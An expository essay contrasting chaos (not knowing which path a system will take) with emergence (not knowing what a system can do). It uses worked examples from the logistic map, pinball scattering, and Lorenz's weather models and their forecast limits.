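# Two kinds of unpredictability: where a system will go (chaos) and what it can do (emergence)

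## Two questions about a system: where it will go and what it can do

Anyone who tries to predict a system can fail in two ways. They may know everything the system can do but not which of those things it will do next, or they may not know what it can do. A weather forecaster in Edinburgh cannot say whether it will rain there three weeks from now, but she can list what might happen, such as rain, snow, fog, a gale or the start of a drought, and the actual weather will almost certainly be on her list. Someone given an unfamiliar machine with a dozen unlabelled switches could not write a list like hers. He could say that the machine might hum or get hot, but anything more would be a guess. Because he doesn't know what the machine can do, he can hardly begin to predict when it will do it.

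Chaos theory, the mathematics of irregular behaviour in systems that follow exact laws, explains much of the forecaster's trouble. The machine owner's trouble usually falls under emergence, a loose word for properties that a whole has and its parts lack. People call both situations "unpredictable", but they differ in practice. More weather stations would help the forecaster, at least for the next few days, while the machine's owner would learn very little about what the switches do from more precise readings of its temperature.

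### The terms

A pendulum on a rigid rod can illustrate the basic terms. Its *state* is everything about it at one moment that is needed to work out the next moment from its rule. The state consists of the rod's angle and its velocity (speed and direction), because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving left or right. The *state space* is the set of all states the model allows, here every combination of angle and velocity. The *rule* is the law or procedure that turns the present state into the next, here Newton's laws of motion. A *parameter* is a number in the rule that stays fixed during a run but can differ between runs, such as the length of the rod. An *input* is anything that reaches the system from outside during a run, such as a push. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states the pendulum passes through in one run.

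A system's *repertoire* is the set of kinds of behaviour it can show across a stated range of starting states, inputs and parameters. A pendulum can hang still, swing to and fro, or go over the top and keep turning. The repertoire depends on the stated range. If the pendulum can only be started by holding the rod at an angle and letting go without a push, it never goes over the top, so turning is not in its repertoire. A *capability* is a kind of behaviour in the repertoire that accomplishes some task when conditions call for it. Keeping a clock to time is a capability of a pendulum. Hail is in the atmosphere's repertoire, but it is not a capability because it accomplishes no task.

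The path question is what state a system will be in after a certain time, given its rule, parameters and starting state. If the system is deterministic, the answer is exactly one state. The repertoire question is whether any permitted start, input or parameter value produces a certain kind of behaviour. The answer is yes or no, and it concerns all the permitted runs together.

One example is enough to answer "yes" to the repertoire question, such as seeing the pendulum go over the top once. A "no" is a claim about every permitted run, so even ten thousand ordinary swings do not establish it. That takes an argument from the rule, for example by showing that a pendulum released from rest never has enough energy to go over the top. *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit* uses a theorem to derive a related asymmetry in evolutionary biology. The argument assumes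 that biologists have a successful predictive theory. They could always use it to map the course that evolution takes, but not always to map the courses that evolution never takes, unless evolution is "progressive" in the paper's technical sense.

### A rule simple enough to run by hand

The logistic map is a one-line rule that biologists use as a rough model of a population from year to year:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

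Here x is the population as a fraction of an upper limit, so it lies between 0 and 1. The parameter r controls how fast a sparse population grows, and the factor (1 − x) represents crowding, which cuts next year's numbers as x nears 1. The whole state is the single number x. As long as r is between 0 and 4, x stays between 0 and 1, because x × (1 − x) is never more than a quarter.

Take r = 2 and a start of 0.2. The next value is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The one after that is 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.4352, and then 2 × 0.4352 × 0.5648, which is about 0.4916. The same start with other values of r gives quite different trajectories:

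| Step | r = 2 | r = 3.2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.3200 | 0.5120 | 0.6400 |
| 2 | 0.4352 | 0.7995 | 0.9216 |
| 3 | 0.4916 | 0.5129 | 0.2890 |
| 4 | 0.4999 | 0.7995 | 0.8219 |
| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.5130 | 0.5854 |

Each entry is the answer to a question about where the system will go. For example, with r = 3.2 and a starting value of 0.2, the state after five steps is 0.5130, which anyone can check by hand.

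A repertoire question about the same rule is whether the population can alternate for ever between a high year and a low year. The middle column suggests that it can, but it covers only five steps and one value of r. School algebra gives a general condition. Let the two alternating values be p and q, so that q = r × p × (1 − p) and p = r × q × (1 − q). Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by p − q gives p + q = 1 + 1/r. Adding the equations and substituting this sum gives p × q = (1 + 1/r)/r. Two different real numbers with a given sum and product exist only if the square of the sum is more than four times the product. This requires 1 + 1/r > 4/r, so the population can alternate in this way only if r > 3.

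So at r = 2 or r = 2.9, no starting population will alternate forever between two values. At every r above 3, up to the limit of 4, at least one will, such as p itself. At r = 3.2 the two formulas give 0.5130 and 0.7995, which match the table. The argument covers infinitely many starting populations without simulating any of them, so a repertoire question is not always harder than a path question. But not every system has a short proof like this, and much of the dispute about whether people can foresee capabilities is about how often such shortcuts are missing.

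### What counts as a kind

The algebra could begin only after someone had chosen the description "alternates for ever between two values", and other descriptions were possible. If the description were broadened to "repeats itself", the populations at r = 2 and r = 3.2 would end up showing the same kind of behaviour, since a population that stays at 0.5 repeats every year. It could also be narrowed to "alternates between 0.5130 and 0.7995", which is true of the behaviour at r = 3.2 but not at r = 3.3. Treating every distinct trajectory as its own kind would make each new start produce something new, while using "stays between 0 and 1" as the only kind would mean nothing new ever appeared, but neither result would be a discovery about the logistic map.

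*A constructive approach to the epistemological problem of emergence in complex systems* (Pascual-García, 2018) makes this dependence on the observer explicit. An observer selects variables and a precision for each. Dividing a variable's range by its precision gives the number of values the observer can tell apart, which is about 60 for a thermometer that runs from −20 to 40 degrees and is read to the nearest degree. Pascual-García calls this selection the observer's "focus" and builds every concept from the characteristics in it. Instrument error limits the precision, but the observer chooses the variables. A behaviour that shows up only in an unrecorded variable therefore cannot be defined within that description. As a result, two careful people can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether a system has done something new.

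Once people have fixed the kind of behavior, the answer to the repertoire question is still a fact about the system, just as the threshold at r = 3 is a fact about the logistic map. But a claim that a system "did something nobody thought possible" is hard to assess until somebody states the kind of behavior and the permitted range.

### Four things a forecaster may lack

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all this data. Such an intellect, he wrote, would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. It is a useful checklist for prediction because Laplace gave it the exact state of the world, a complete rule for how it changes and unlimited computing power, any of which human forecasters may lack.

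If the demon loses the exact state and knows only that the population started somewhere between 0.19 and 0.21, its answers to path questions become ranges. At r = 2, the range widens from 0.020 to 0.024 at the first step, narrows to about 0.017 at the second, and keeps shrinking. At r = 4, small errors tend to grow, which is the sensitive dependence that defines chaos. Losing the exact state doesn't affect the repertoire question, because that question already covers every permitted start and the proof about alternation didn't use the actual one.

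Without the rule, both questions are harder to answer, though not always equally so. At r = 2 the largest value the map can produce is 0.5, so x never exceeds that after the first step. An observer who starts later can collect a century of records and never learn what the rule does to a population of 0.9. Many different rules would fit those records perfectly and forecast next year correctly, but they could give completely different results if settlers brought in animals and pushed the population to 0.9. An observer can therefore forecast well while knowing almost nothing about what the system can do under other conditions.

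Even someone who knows a system's state and rule may lack the computing power to work out the consequences. A path question takes one run, however long. A repertoire question may need a run from every permitted starting state if no proof is available. A row of 100 switches, each on or off, has 2^100 starting states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion runs a second, checking them all would take around 40 trillion years.

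Laplace's demon would need concepts, which Laplace did not mention. It could give the position of every water molecule above Edinburgh at noon, but it could not say whether it was raining until someone explained which arrangements of molecules count as rain. Until the demon has a way of grouping states, nobody can ask it the repertoire question.

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem. In *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems*, Wedgwood, McGivern and Harris (2026) point out that researchers describe a single nerve cell's electrical behaviour by the currents that flow into and out of it, but describe a network's by its firing rates and how much its cells fire in step. There is generally no explicit mathematical way to translate one description into the other. A complete account of one cell's currents would not include the idea of firing in step. Wedgwood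 and colleagues therefore list the difficulty of defining a behaviour separately from the difficulty of predicting it.

### Earlier versions of the contrast

Philosophers and scientists have drawn similar distinctions before, though seldom exactly this one. The philosopher Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, distinguished inductive from theoretical predictability. People can predict a property inductively if they have observed that it appears whenever a system has a certain microscopic structure. They can predict it theoretically if they can derive it from knowledge of the structure alone. The early twentieth-century emergentists denied only that emergent properties could be predicted theoretically. Kim gave two reasons why theoretical prediction might fail. The theory of the parts may not contain the concept of the new property, or people may know the property from experience but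 be unable to tell whether a new structure will produce it or some other one. He still counted a property as predictable if deriving it took an enormous amount of calculation.

Kim distinguishes two grounds for a prediction, past observation and derivation from the parts, whereas the path and repertoire questions distinguish two things to predict. But his distinction explains why the Edinburgh forecaster has a list and the machine owner has none. She did not need to derive snow from the physics of water vapour, because people have seen it snow. He has no such record and would have to work from the machine's parts. Kim also thought that the early emergentists were wrong about chemistry and biology, though understandably, since they wrote before solid-state physics and molecular biology. A property that nobody can derive today may therefore become derivable as science improves.

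*Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information* (2010) makes a statistical distinction between two kinds of features. An observer can predict some features of a run by watching other runs of the same system, but can predict others only from that particular run's past. The first kind includes the fact that January is cold in Edinburgh, and the second includes the arrival of a front tomorrow. The paper calls these weak and strong emergence, though most philosophers use those terms differently.

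The computer scientist Fromm came closest to this contrast in *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006), which asked whether engineers could deliberately build systems with emergent properties. He observed that forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well and the seasons roughly, but do badly with the time between. He thought the same might hold for complex systems generally, so that people could learn which types of behaviour appear, "but not when and where exactly". He argued that engineering such systems makes sense only if engineers know which kinds of emergent property can appear. He gave no general method for deriving these kinds in advance, and argued that engineers would have to find them by simulation and experiment, as scientists do with nature. The weather comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because centuries of observation had already shown which kinds of weather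 occur.

In *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to the social sciences, the physicist McKenzie (2025) distinguishes three senses of prediction. Dynamical prediction concerns the future of a chaotic system, and so the question of where a system will go. Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole solely from the properties and interactions of the parts. Historical prediction means that someone foresaw a phenomenon before experimenters found it. McKenzie reports that theorists knew the laws that electrons and atomic nuclei obey, yet failed to predict most of the new states of matter that experimenters discovered, including superfluid helium, quasicrystals and several families of superconductor.

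An inexact starting state had little to do with those failures, and the rule was known. That leaves too little computing power or missing concepts, and the record doesn't neatly separate the two. A hint comes from the successful predictions, which include topological insulators (materials that conduct at their surfaces but not inside) and Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases (in which atoms fall into a single shared quantum state). In each successful case that McKenzie lists, theorists worked from a simplified model that kept only a few features of the material, not from the full microscopic description of a particular chemical compound.

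## Chaos: an unpredictable path within a known range

The physicists who failed to predict superfluid helium knew the rule but missed a kind of behaviour. The logistic map at r = 4 poses the opposite problem. A forecaster can apply its rule on a pocket calculator and can describe its long-run behaviour exactly. But if she measures the starting population to within a millionth, she loses track of it after about twenty steps. The table follows two populations that start a millionth apart. (The gaps come from unrounded values.)

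| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.200001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.585421 | 0.585381 | 0.000039 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.148746 | 0.00091 |
| 11 | 0.503924 | 0.506484 | 0.0026 |
| 12 | 0.999938 | 0.999832 | 0.00011 |
| 15 | 0.003936 | 0.010723 | 0.0068 |
| 18 | 0.231730 | 0.544455 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.820014 | 0.031369 | 0.79 |

The two runs differ by less than a hundredth for fifteen steps, but by step 20 one population is at 82% of its upper limit and the other is at 3%.

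The map is deterministic, so a second run from exactly 0.2 would reproduce the first run digit for digit. Laplace's demon, which knows the exact state, could predict either run forever. But as ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook, points out, nobody can specify a physical state to infinitely many digits. A forecaster therefore always starts with a small cluster of possible states and has to work out what happens to all of them.

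### What makes a system chaotic

A deterministic system is chaotic on a bounded region of its state space if small errors there become large and trajectories keep returning near every part of the region. More precisely, the first condition, called *sensitive dependence*, requires some fixed distance, say a tenth, such that every state in the region has other states arbitrarily close to it whose trajectories are at some time at least that far from its own. The second requires that, for any two patches of the region, however small, some trajectory leads from one to the other.

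The region is often an *attractor*, the part of state space that trajectories approach and then stay in. At r = 2 the logistic map's attractor is the single value 0.5, and at r = 3.2 it is the pair 0.5130 and 0.7995. Neither attractor is chaotic. At r = 4 the chaotic region is the whole range from 0 to 1.

Error growth alone does not make a system chaotic. Under the rule next x = 2x, a start at 0.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and so on, while a start at 0.500001 gives 1.000002, 2.000004, 4.000008 and so on. The gap doubles at every step, but the system is easy to forecast because the error stays at two parts in a million of x. Also, x never returns to an earlier value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses a similar rule, which multiplies x by 1.1, to show that a system can be unstable and never repeat itself without being chaotic.

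A bounded system in which small differences grow large is not necessarily chaotic. Suppose someone releases one frictionless pendulum from 30 degrees and another from 31. The wider swing takes slightly longer, so the two drift out of step until one is moving left while the other moves right. The small difference has become large, but each pendulum repeats its own swing forever and never passes through the other's states.

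A chaotic system pulls neighbouring trajectories apart, but it also folds separated ones back together, which keeps them within bounds. ChaosBook compares this to a baker stretching and folding dough. At r = 4 the logistic map stretches the lower half of the range, from 0 to 0.5, over the whole range from 0 to 1. It folds the upper half back over the same range in reverse, so 0.2 and 0.8 both go to 0.64.

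Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on one definition of chaos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians often prefer Robert Devaney's, which adds a third condition to the two above. It requires that every state in the region have states arbitrarily close to it whose trajectories repeat. Scientists usually call a system chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast errors grow, is positive. The encyclopedia lists counterexamples to every candidate definition. These matter for borderline systems, but the logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic under both Devaney's definition and the Lyapunov definition.

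### How fast errors grow

At r = 4, the gap between two populations x and x + d becomes 4d(1 − 2x − d) after one step, which is close to 4(1 − 2x) times d when d is tiny. How much an error grows therefore depends on the size of the population. A step multiplies a tiny error by almost 4 near 0 or 1 and by 2.4 at 0.2, but shrinks it almost to nothing close to 0.5. This is why the gap in the table shrank about 24-fold between steps 11 and 12, when the populations were near 0.5.

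Over a whole run these factors multiply, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average of those logarithms over an endless run:

λ = long-run average of ln |4(1 − 2x)|

On average, each step multiplies a tiny error by e^λ, where e is about 2.718. In the long run, the error grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

At r = 4, λ equals ln 2, about 0.693, which means that errors double at each step on average. Writing the population as x = sin²(θ) shows why. The next population is then 4 sin²(θ) cos²(θ), which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. λ has this value for almost every starting population. A starting population of exactly 0.5 is an exception, because it goes to 1, then to 0, and stays there.

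The same trick gives the population after n steps as sin²(2ⁿθ), so a forecaster can find the population at step 1,000 without working out the 999 steps before it. But if her starting value is inexact, the formula multiplies her error in θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, however much computing power she has. *On a generalization of the logistic map* extends the formula to a family of related maps.

The exponent also gives an estimate of how far ahead she can see. If an initial error δ grows to δe^(λT) after a time T, it reaches the largest error she can tolerate, Δ, when

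T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 1, the full width of the range, T is 13.8 divided by 0.693, or about 20 steps, which matches the table. If she measures a thousand times more accurately, to within a billionth, she gains ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 more steps. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 10. The gap between the two pendulums, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to time, so measuring the release angle a thousand times more accurately would keep a forecast good for about a thousand times as long.

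The quantity 1/λ is called the Lyapunov time, and *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that meaningful forecasts reach no further than two or three Lyapunov times. At r = 4 that would be only three or four steps, far short of the 20 calculated above. An error grows between 7-fold and 20-fold over that span, so the convention suits only a forecaster whose largest tolerable error is just 7 to 20 times her measurement error. The Lyapunov time also varies widely between systems. It is about 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion and about five million years for the solar system, so astronomers can say where the planets will be next year even though the solar system is chaotic.

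*Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives the formula for T and explains its limits. The exponent λ describes an infinitely small error over an infinitely long time, but real errors and forecast periods are finite. *Predictability in the large* points out that in systems with many time scales, such as the atmosphere, the horizon may be unrelated to the largest Lyapunov exponent.

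### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The arithmetic also applies to solid objects. A standard example in chaos theory is a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three identical disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The physicist Pierre Gaspard and the chemist Stuart Rice were the first to analyse it in detail, according to Chalkdust's *Chaotic scattering*. Heninger (2023) used it in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* to work out how many bounces anyone could predict.

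Suppose the ball is heading for a disk of radius R, along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. If b is off by a small amount, db, then θ is off by at least db/R. The ball leaves at the same angle as it arrived, so its new direction is off by twice the error in θ. After crossing a gap of length L to the next disk, it is off course by at least (2L/R) × db. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

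Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre could miss it. A more typical error of a tenth of a millimetre exceeds the radius at the fourth bounce. Heninger left out errors in the ball's velocity, which would make prediction harder still, and he presents twelve bounces as the limit of prediction for any player, however intelligent.

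In this game, unlike in the logistic map, almost every ball eventually escapes. Only the rare trajectories that stay between the disks are chaotic. ChaosBook notes that one or two disks would not produce chaos, because trajectories would separate and never meet again.

Each time the ball leaves a disk and stays in play, it can only go to one of the other two. If the disks stand far enough apart, a ball leaving a given disk can follow any of 2¹², or 4,096, sequences of disks over its next twelve bounces. The player can list all of these sequences before launching the ball, but he cannot say which one it will follow.

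### What remains predictable

ChaosBook says that when individual trajectories cannot be predicted, theory studies the space of possible outcomes and averages over it instead. The logistic map at r = 4 is a good example because its averages have an exact formula.

If a forecaster knows nothing about the starting population and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance that it is above 0.9 is 10%. The next population will be above 0.9 if the present one is within about 0.158 of 0.5, so after one step the chance is 31.6%. It falls to 22.7% after two steps and 21.0% after three, then settles at 20.5%.

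*Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) does the same for the whole distribution. Every population x below 1 has two possible predecessors, ½ + ½√(1 − x) and ½ − ½√(1 − x). To find how densely populations cluster around x after a step, one adds the densities at the two predecessors and divides by 4√(1 − x), the factor by which the map stretches the range there. Repeating this without end gives

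density at x = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

One more step leaves this distribution unchanged. The population is below x for a fraction (2/π) arcsin √x of the time, with the arcsine in radians. At x = 0.9 this is 79.5%, so the population is above 0.9 for the remaining 20.5% of the time, which matches the earlier figure. It is also below 0.1 for 20.5% of the time, but in the middle tenth of the range, between 0.45 and 0.55, for only 6.4%.

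A single long run from almost every starting population shows the same shares. So the forecaster can give a 20.5% chance that the population will be above 0.9 at step 1,000. Measuring today's population to within a millionth would not improve that forecast. At most other parameter values where the map is chaotic, no such formula exists, so she would have to estimate the distribution numerically.

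### How the past stops mattering

In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, Werndl (2009) asked how chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way that other deterministic systems are not. Many philosophers, physicists and mathematicians had answered that errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially over short periods. Werndl argued that this answer misreads the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that errors grow exponentially on average over an infinite run, but during a particular stretch of that run they may grow slowly or even shrink.

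The logistic map supports her point. *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* finds that, at r = 4, the one-step rate of error growth ranges from minus infinity to ln 4. A step shrinks a tiny error whenever the population lies between 0.375 and 0.625. In the long run, this happens on about 16% of steps, while errors more than double on two-thirds of them. Forecasters can use such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, even in a chaotic system, forecasts do well in the parts of state space where errors shrink.

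Another answer was that, in a chaotic system, no starting measurement, however precise, keeps a forecast within a given error indefinitely. Werndl accepts this, but it is also true of the non-chaotic rule next x = 2x. She says that requiring the system to be bounded does not help, because some chaotic systems are unbounded, and forecasts for many bounded, non-chaotic systems, like the pendulums, also drift outside a fixed tolerance.

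She proposed defining chaos by *mixing* instead, and illustrated it with a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water until every part of the water holds its share. Let A and B be two parts of the state space, and let μ(A) and μ(B) be the long-run shares of time that the system spends in them. The system is mixing if, for every choice of A and B, as n grows, the chance of being in A now and in B after n steps approaches μ(A) × μ(B), which is what it would be if the two events were independent.

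At r = 4, for example, suppose a forecaster learns only that the population is above 0.9 this year. How likely is it to be above 0.9 in a later year? The answer follows from the angle-doubling rule:

| Years later | Chance of a population above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 18.8% |
| 6 | 21.1% |
| 7 | 20.3% |
| 8 | 20.3% |
| Long-run share | 20.5% |

A crash always follows a year this crowded, so the forecaster can rule out another crowded year immediately afterward. From the sixth year on, the observation changes the probability she gives by less than one percentage point. Werndl calls an earlier event "approximately probabilistically irrelevant" when knowing about it changes the probability of the later event by less than some chosen small amount.

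Her answer to the original question is that in a chaotic system, all sufficiently distant past events are irrelevant in this sense, whatever event one wants to predict and however small a difference in probability one cares about. More precise observations stay useful for longer, but none with a margin of error stays useful forever. For the pendulums, the distant past remains relevant. If one was swinging through 30 degrees a century ago and there is no friction, it is swinging through 30 degrees now.

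Her case depends on whether chaotic systems mix and others don't, and she checked this against the main classes of systems that researchers agree are chaotic or not. Mathematicians have proved that the chaotic systems in many of these classes mix. Less has been proved about frictionless systems that combine regular and irregular motion, and for these she relies partly on numerical experiments.

In some irregular systems, one fact about the past also remains useful for prediction indefinitely. At some values of r below 4, for example, the population varies irregularly but alternates between a high band and a low one. A forecaster who knows that it was in the high band in year 0 can predict which band it will be in a million years later. For such cases Werndl offers a broader definition, which requires mixing only within each band when the population is sampled every second year. Under this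 definition, she has to limit her conclusion to past events that could have led to the band in question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that defining chaos as mixing would count much linear behaviour as chaotic, and it favours definitions that require errors to grow exponentially or trajectories to stretch and fold. Werndl replies that some mixing systems without a positive Lyapunov exponent separate neighbouring trajectories faster, for arbitrarily long periods, than systems that have one. She is right that the exponent, a long-run average, is a poor guide to the next few steps. But a forecaster can't learn from mixing alone how long her measurements will stay useful, because "sufficiently distant" could mean six years or six billion years. She still needs an estimate of how fast errors grow.

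### Order in the large, disorder in the small

The philosopher Peter Smith had given a different answer in *Explaining Chaos* (1998). He thought that growing errors were nothing new, since they occur even when a number is repeatedly doubled. He argued that the novelty was finding "exponential error inflation with the tight confinement of trajectories by an attractor". On this view, a forecaster can predict roughly which range of states a chaotic system will settle into, but not the path it will take within that range.

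Smith's description fits the best-known chaotic system well. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of a fluid that circulates because it is warm below and cool above:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = 28x − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how strongly the fluid circulates, while y and z describe how temperature varies within it. From almost any starting point, the trajectory approaches an attractor shaped like butterfly wings. It then loops around one wing or the other, switching between them at irregular intervals. Two trajectories that begin side by side can soon be on different wings, but neither leaves the attractor. The share of time a trajectory spends in each part of the attractor over the long run is also the same for almost all starting points nearby.

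Werndl objected that many chaotic systems have no attractor. In systems without friction, a set of states keeps the same volume as it evolves, so trajectories from a large region cannot all converge on a smaller one. The logistic map at r = 4 also has no attractor in her sense, because the chaos covers the whole range and leaves no states outside it to be drawn in. If large-scale predictability means being drawn to an attractor, Smith's combination cannot be the distinguishing feature of chaos in general.

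She also argued that it does not distinguish chaos even among systems that have attractors. One example is a flat disk on which every trajectory circles the centre for ever, while every trajectory that starts outside is drawn towards the disk. The large-scale outcome is predictable. Werndl does not say so, but her argument requires the inner circles to turn at a different rate from the outer ones. Two neighbouring trajectories will then drift apart until they are on opposite sides of the centre, so small-scale predictions fail even though the system is not chaotic.

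This example is a weaker objection to Smith than the systems that have no attractor. Smith wrote of exponential error growth, but the gap between two circling trajectories grows only in proportion to time. Werndl had already replaced Smith's exponential condition with a weaker one, arguing that chaotic errors need not grow exponentially over any given period. A defender of Smith could instead require errors to grow exponentially on average over the long run, which would exclude the disk but would not help with systems without an attractor.

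But a forecaster can know something about the distant future without an attractor. At r = 4, she can use the long-run distribution instead. Because of mixing, the probability she forecasts for a population above 0.9 approaches 20.5% as her measurement of the starting population becomes less useful, whatever range of starting values the measurement left open.

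## Weather and climate: what can be forecast and how far ahead

A forecaster can predict the logistic map at r = 4 about ten steps further ahead each time she measures the starting population a thousand times more accurately. Meteorologists could likewise always see further ahead by measuring better if weather behaved like Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of a heated fluid, but apparently not if it behaved like another model he published in 1969. People often confuse the two results because both are called the "butterfly effect".

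### Two models and two butterfly effects

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed that if a system stays within bounds and never repeats, small changes to its starting state ordinarily lead to very different states later. His example was the three-equation model with the butterfly-shaped attractor. Its Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so every thousandfold reduction in the starting error extends a forecast by about 7.6 units, or roughly ten more loops around the attractor.

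Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, modelled a fluid with motions of many sizes, from the largest weather systems down to small eddies. He proposed that in some fluids a small initial error makes a forecast no better than a randomly chosen state after a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Such a fluid is still deterministic, so a forecaster with no initial error could predict it forever, but any error, however small, would limit the forecast to that finite time.

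Lorenz first noticed sensitive dependence when he restarted a weather simulation from the rounded numbers on a printout. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, in 1963 he quoted a colleague's remark that one flap of a seagull's wings could alter the weather forever. The butterfly came from the title of a 1972 talk, a question about whether a flap of its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

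Most people now use "butterfly effect" for sensitive dependence of any kind. Palmer, Doering and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue from the historical record that Lorenz meant the stronger claim he made in 1969. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, adds that the 1963 equations could not have been used to answer the question in the talk, since they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

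### How small eddies limit forecasts of large storms

A storm system 1,000 km across contains clouds a few kilometres wide, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Suppose forecasters measure the large motions perfectly but miss everything below a certain size. Their forecast of the smallest eddies is soon worthless. Those eddies stir the slightly larger ones around them, so the forecast of the larger ones goes wrong too. The error spreads to larger and larger motions until it affects the forecast of the storm itself.

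An error in the forecast grows in stages, from small eddies to larger ones, and the forecast horizon for the storm is the total time these stages take. With finer measurements, the error starts in smaller eddies and has more stages to go through. But small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so each added stage is shorter than the one before.

Turbulence theory gives an estimate of how much shorter. In the relevant kind of turbulence, an eddy's typical speed varies as the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, and so varies as size to the power 2/3. An eddy an eighth as large moves half as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. The total is then

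1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the time at the largest size. The table shows the sum for a storm of 1,000 km, if errors at the next size down take five days to ruin the forecast of it.

| Smallest eddies measured | Time added by this size | Horizon for the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 days | 5.0 days |
| 500 km | 3.1 days | 8.1 days |
| 250 km | 2.0 days | 10.1 days |
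| 125 km | 1.3 days | 11.4 days |
| 62.5 km | 0.8 days | 12.2 days |
| About 1 km | 1.2 hours | 13.4 days |
| No lower limit | | 13.5 days |

Measuring every eddy smaller than a kilometre would extend the forecast by about two hours. The five-day figure was assumed to keep the numbers round, so 13.5 days is not an estimate for the real atmosphere. In Lorenz's own calculation, motions the size of a cumulus cloud could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest motions a few weeks ahead.

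Palmer makes the same point with a ratio of one half. If a model forecasts storms well for seven days, the first halving of its grid spacing adds three and a half days, and each later halving adds half as much time as the one before, then even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast only to fourteen days.

All of this depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. The factor of 0.63 applies when energy varies as the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) to the power −5/3. If the power were −3, small eddies would have much less energy and would take as long to turn over as large ones. Each halving would then extend the horizon by the same amount of time, as in the 1963 model, so the horizon would have no limit.

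The atmosphere has roughly the −3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems and the −5/3 spectrum at smaller scales. In a doctoral thesis, Leung found that the −3 range substantially damps the fast growth of errors, and that this fast growth may appear only once global models begin to resolve scales of a few kilometres.

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, also checked Lorenz's guess that a −3 spectrum would allow unlimited forecasts. They recomputed his model and then simulated the underlying equation directly, using five pairs of runs that differed only slightly at the start. In both cases, the times still shrank with eddy size, though slowly. If that pattern continued to ever smaller eddies, the times would add up to about 29 times the largest term in Lorenz's model and 6.5 times the largest in the direct simulation. Forecasts therefore seem to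 have a limit even in this borderline case, though a more distant one.

Lorenz's model uses an equation for two-dimensional flow but assumes a −5/3 spectrum, whereas such flow normally produces a −3 spectrum when large-scale forces drive it. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this mismatch the main objection to the model. Their calculations largely answered it, because they found that the spectrum matters much more than the choice of equation. Not everyone accepts the general picture, however. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used equations for frictionless two-dimensional flow and found that interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable.

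### What mathematicians have proved

The Navier–Stokes equations are the standard equations of fluid motion. For two-dimensional flow, mathematicians have proved that each starting state leads to exactly one solution and that

error at time T ≤ L(T) × starting error

where L(T) is a finite number. A forecaster who wants an error below ε at time T therefore needs only a starting error below ε/L(T). She can do this for any T, so two-dimensional flow has no finite forecast limit, whatever its energy spectrum.

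This appears to contradict Lorenz, whose model was two-dimensional. Leung and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the size of L(T), which depends on how sharply the velocity varies from place to place. With a spectrum shallower than −3, small eddies dominate that variation, and L(T) grows exponentially as a model includes smaller ones, much faster than the starting error shrinks. L(T) stops growing only at the size where viscosity, the fluid's stickiness, smooths eddies away. For a model with a 10 km grid, that size is at least ten million times smaller, or about a millimetre. The flow is predictable without limit in principle, but forecasters could use this only by measuring and computing the air almost millimetre by millimetre.

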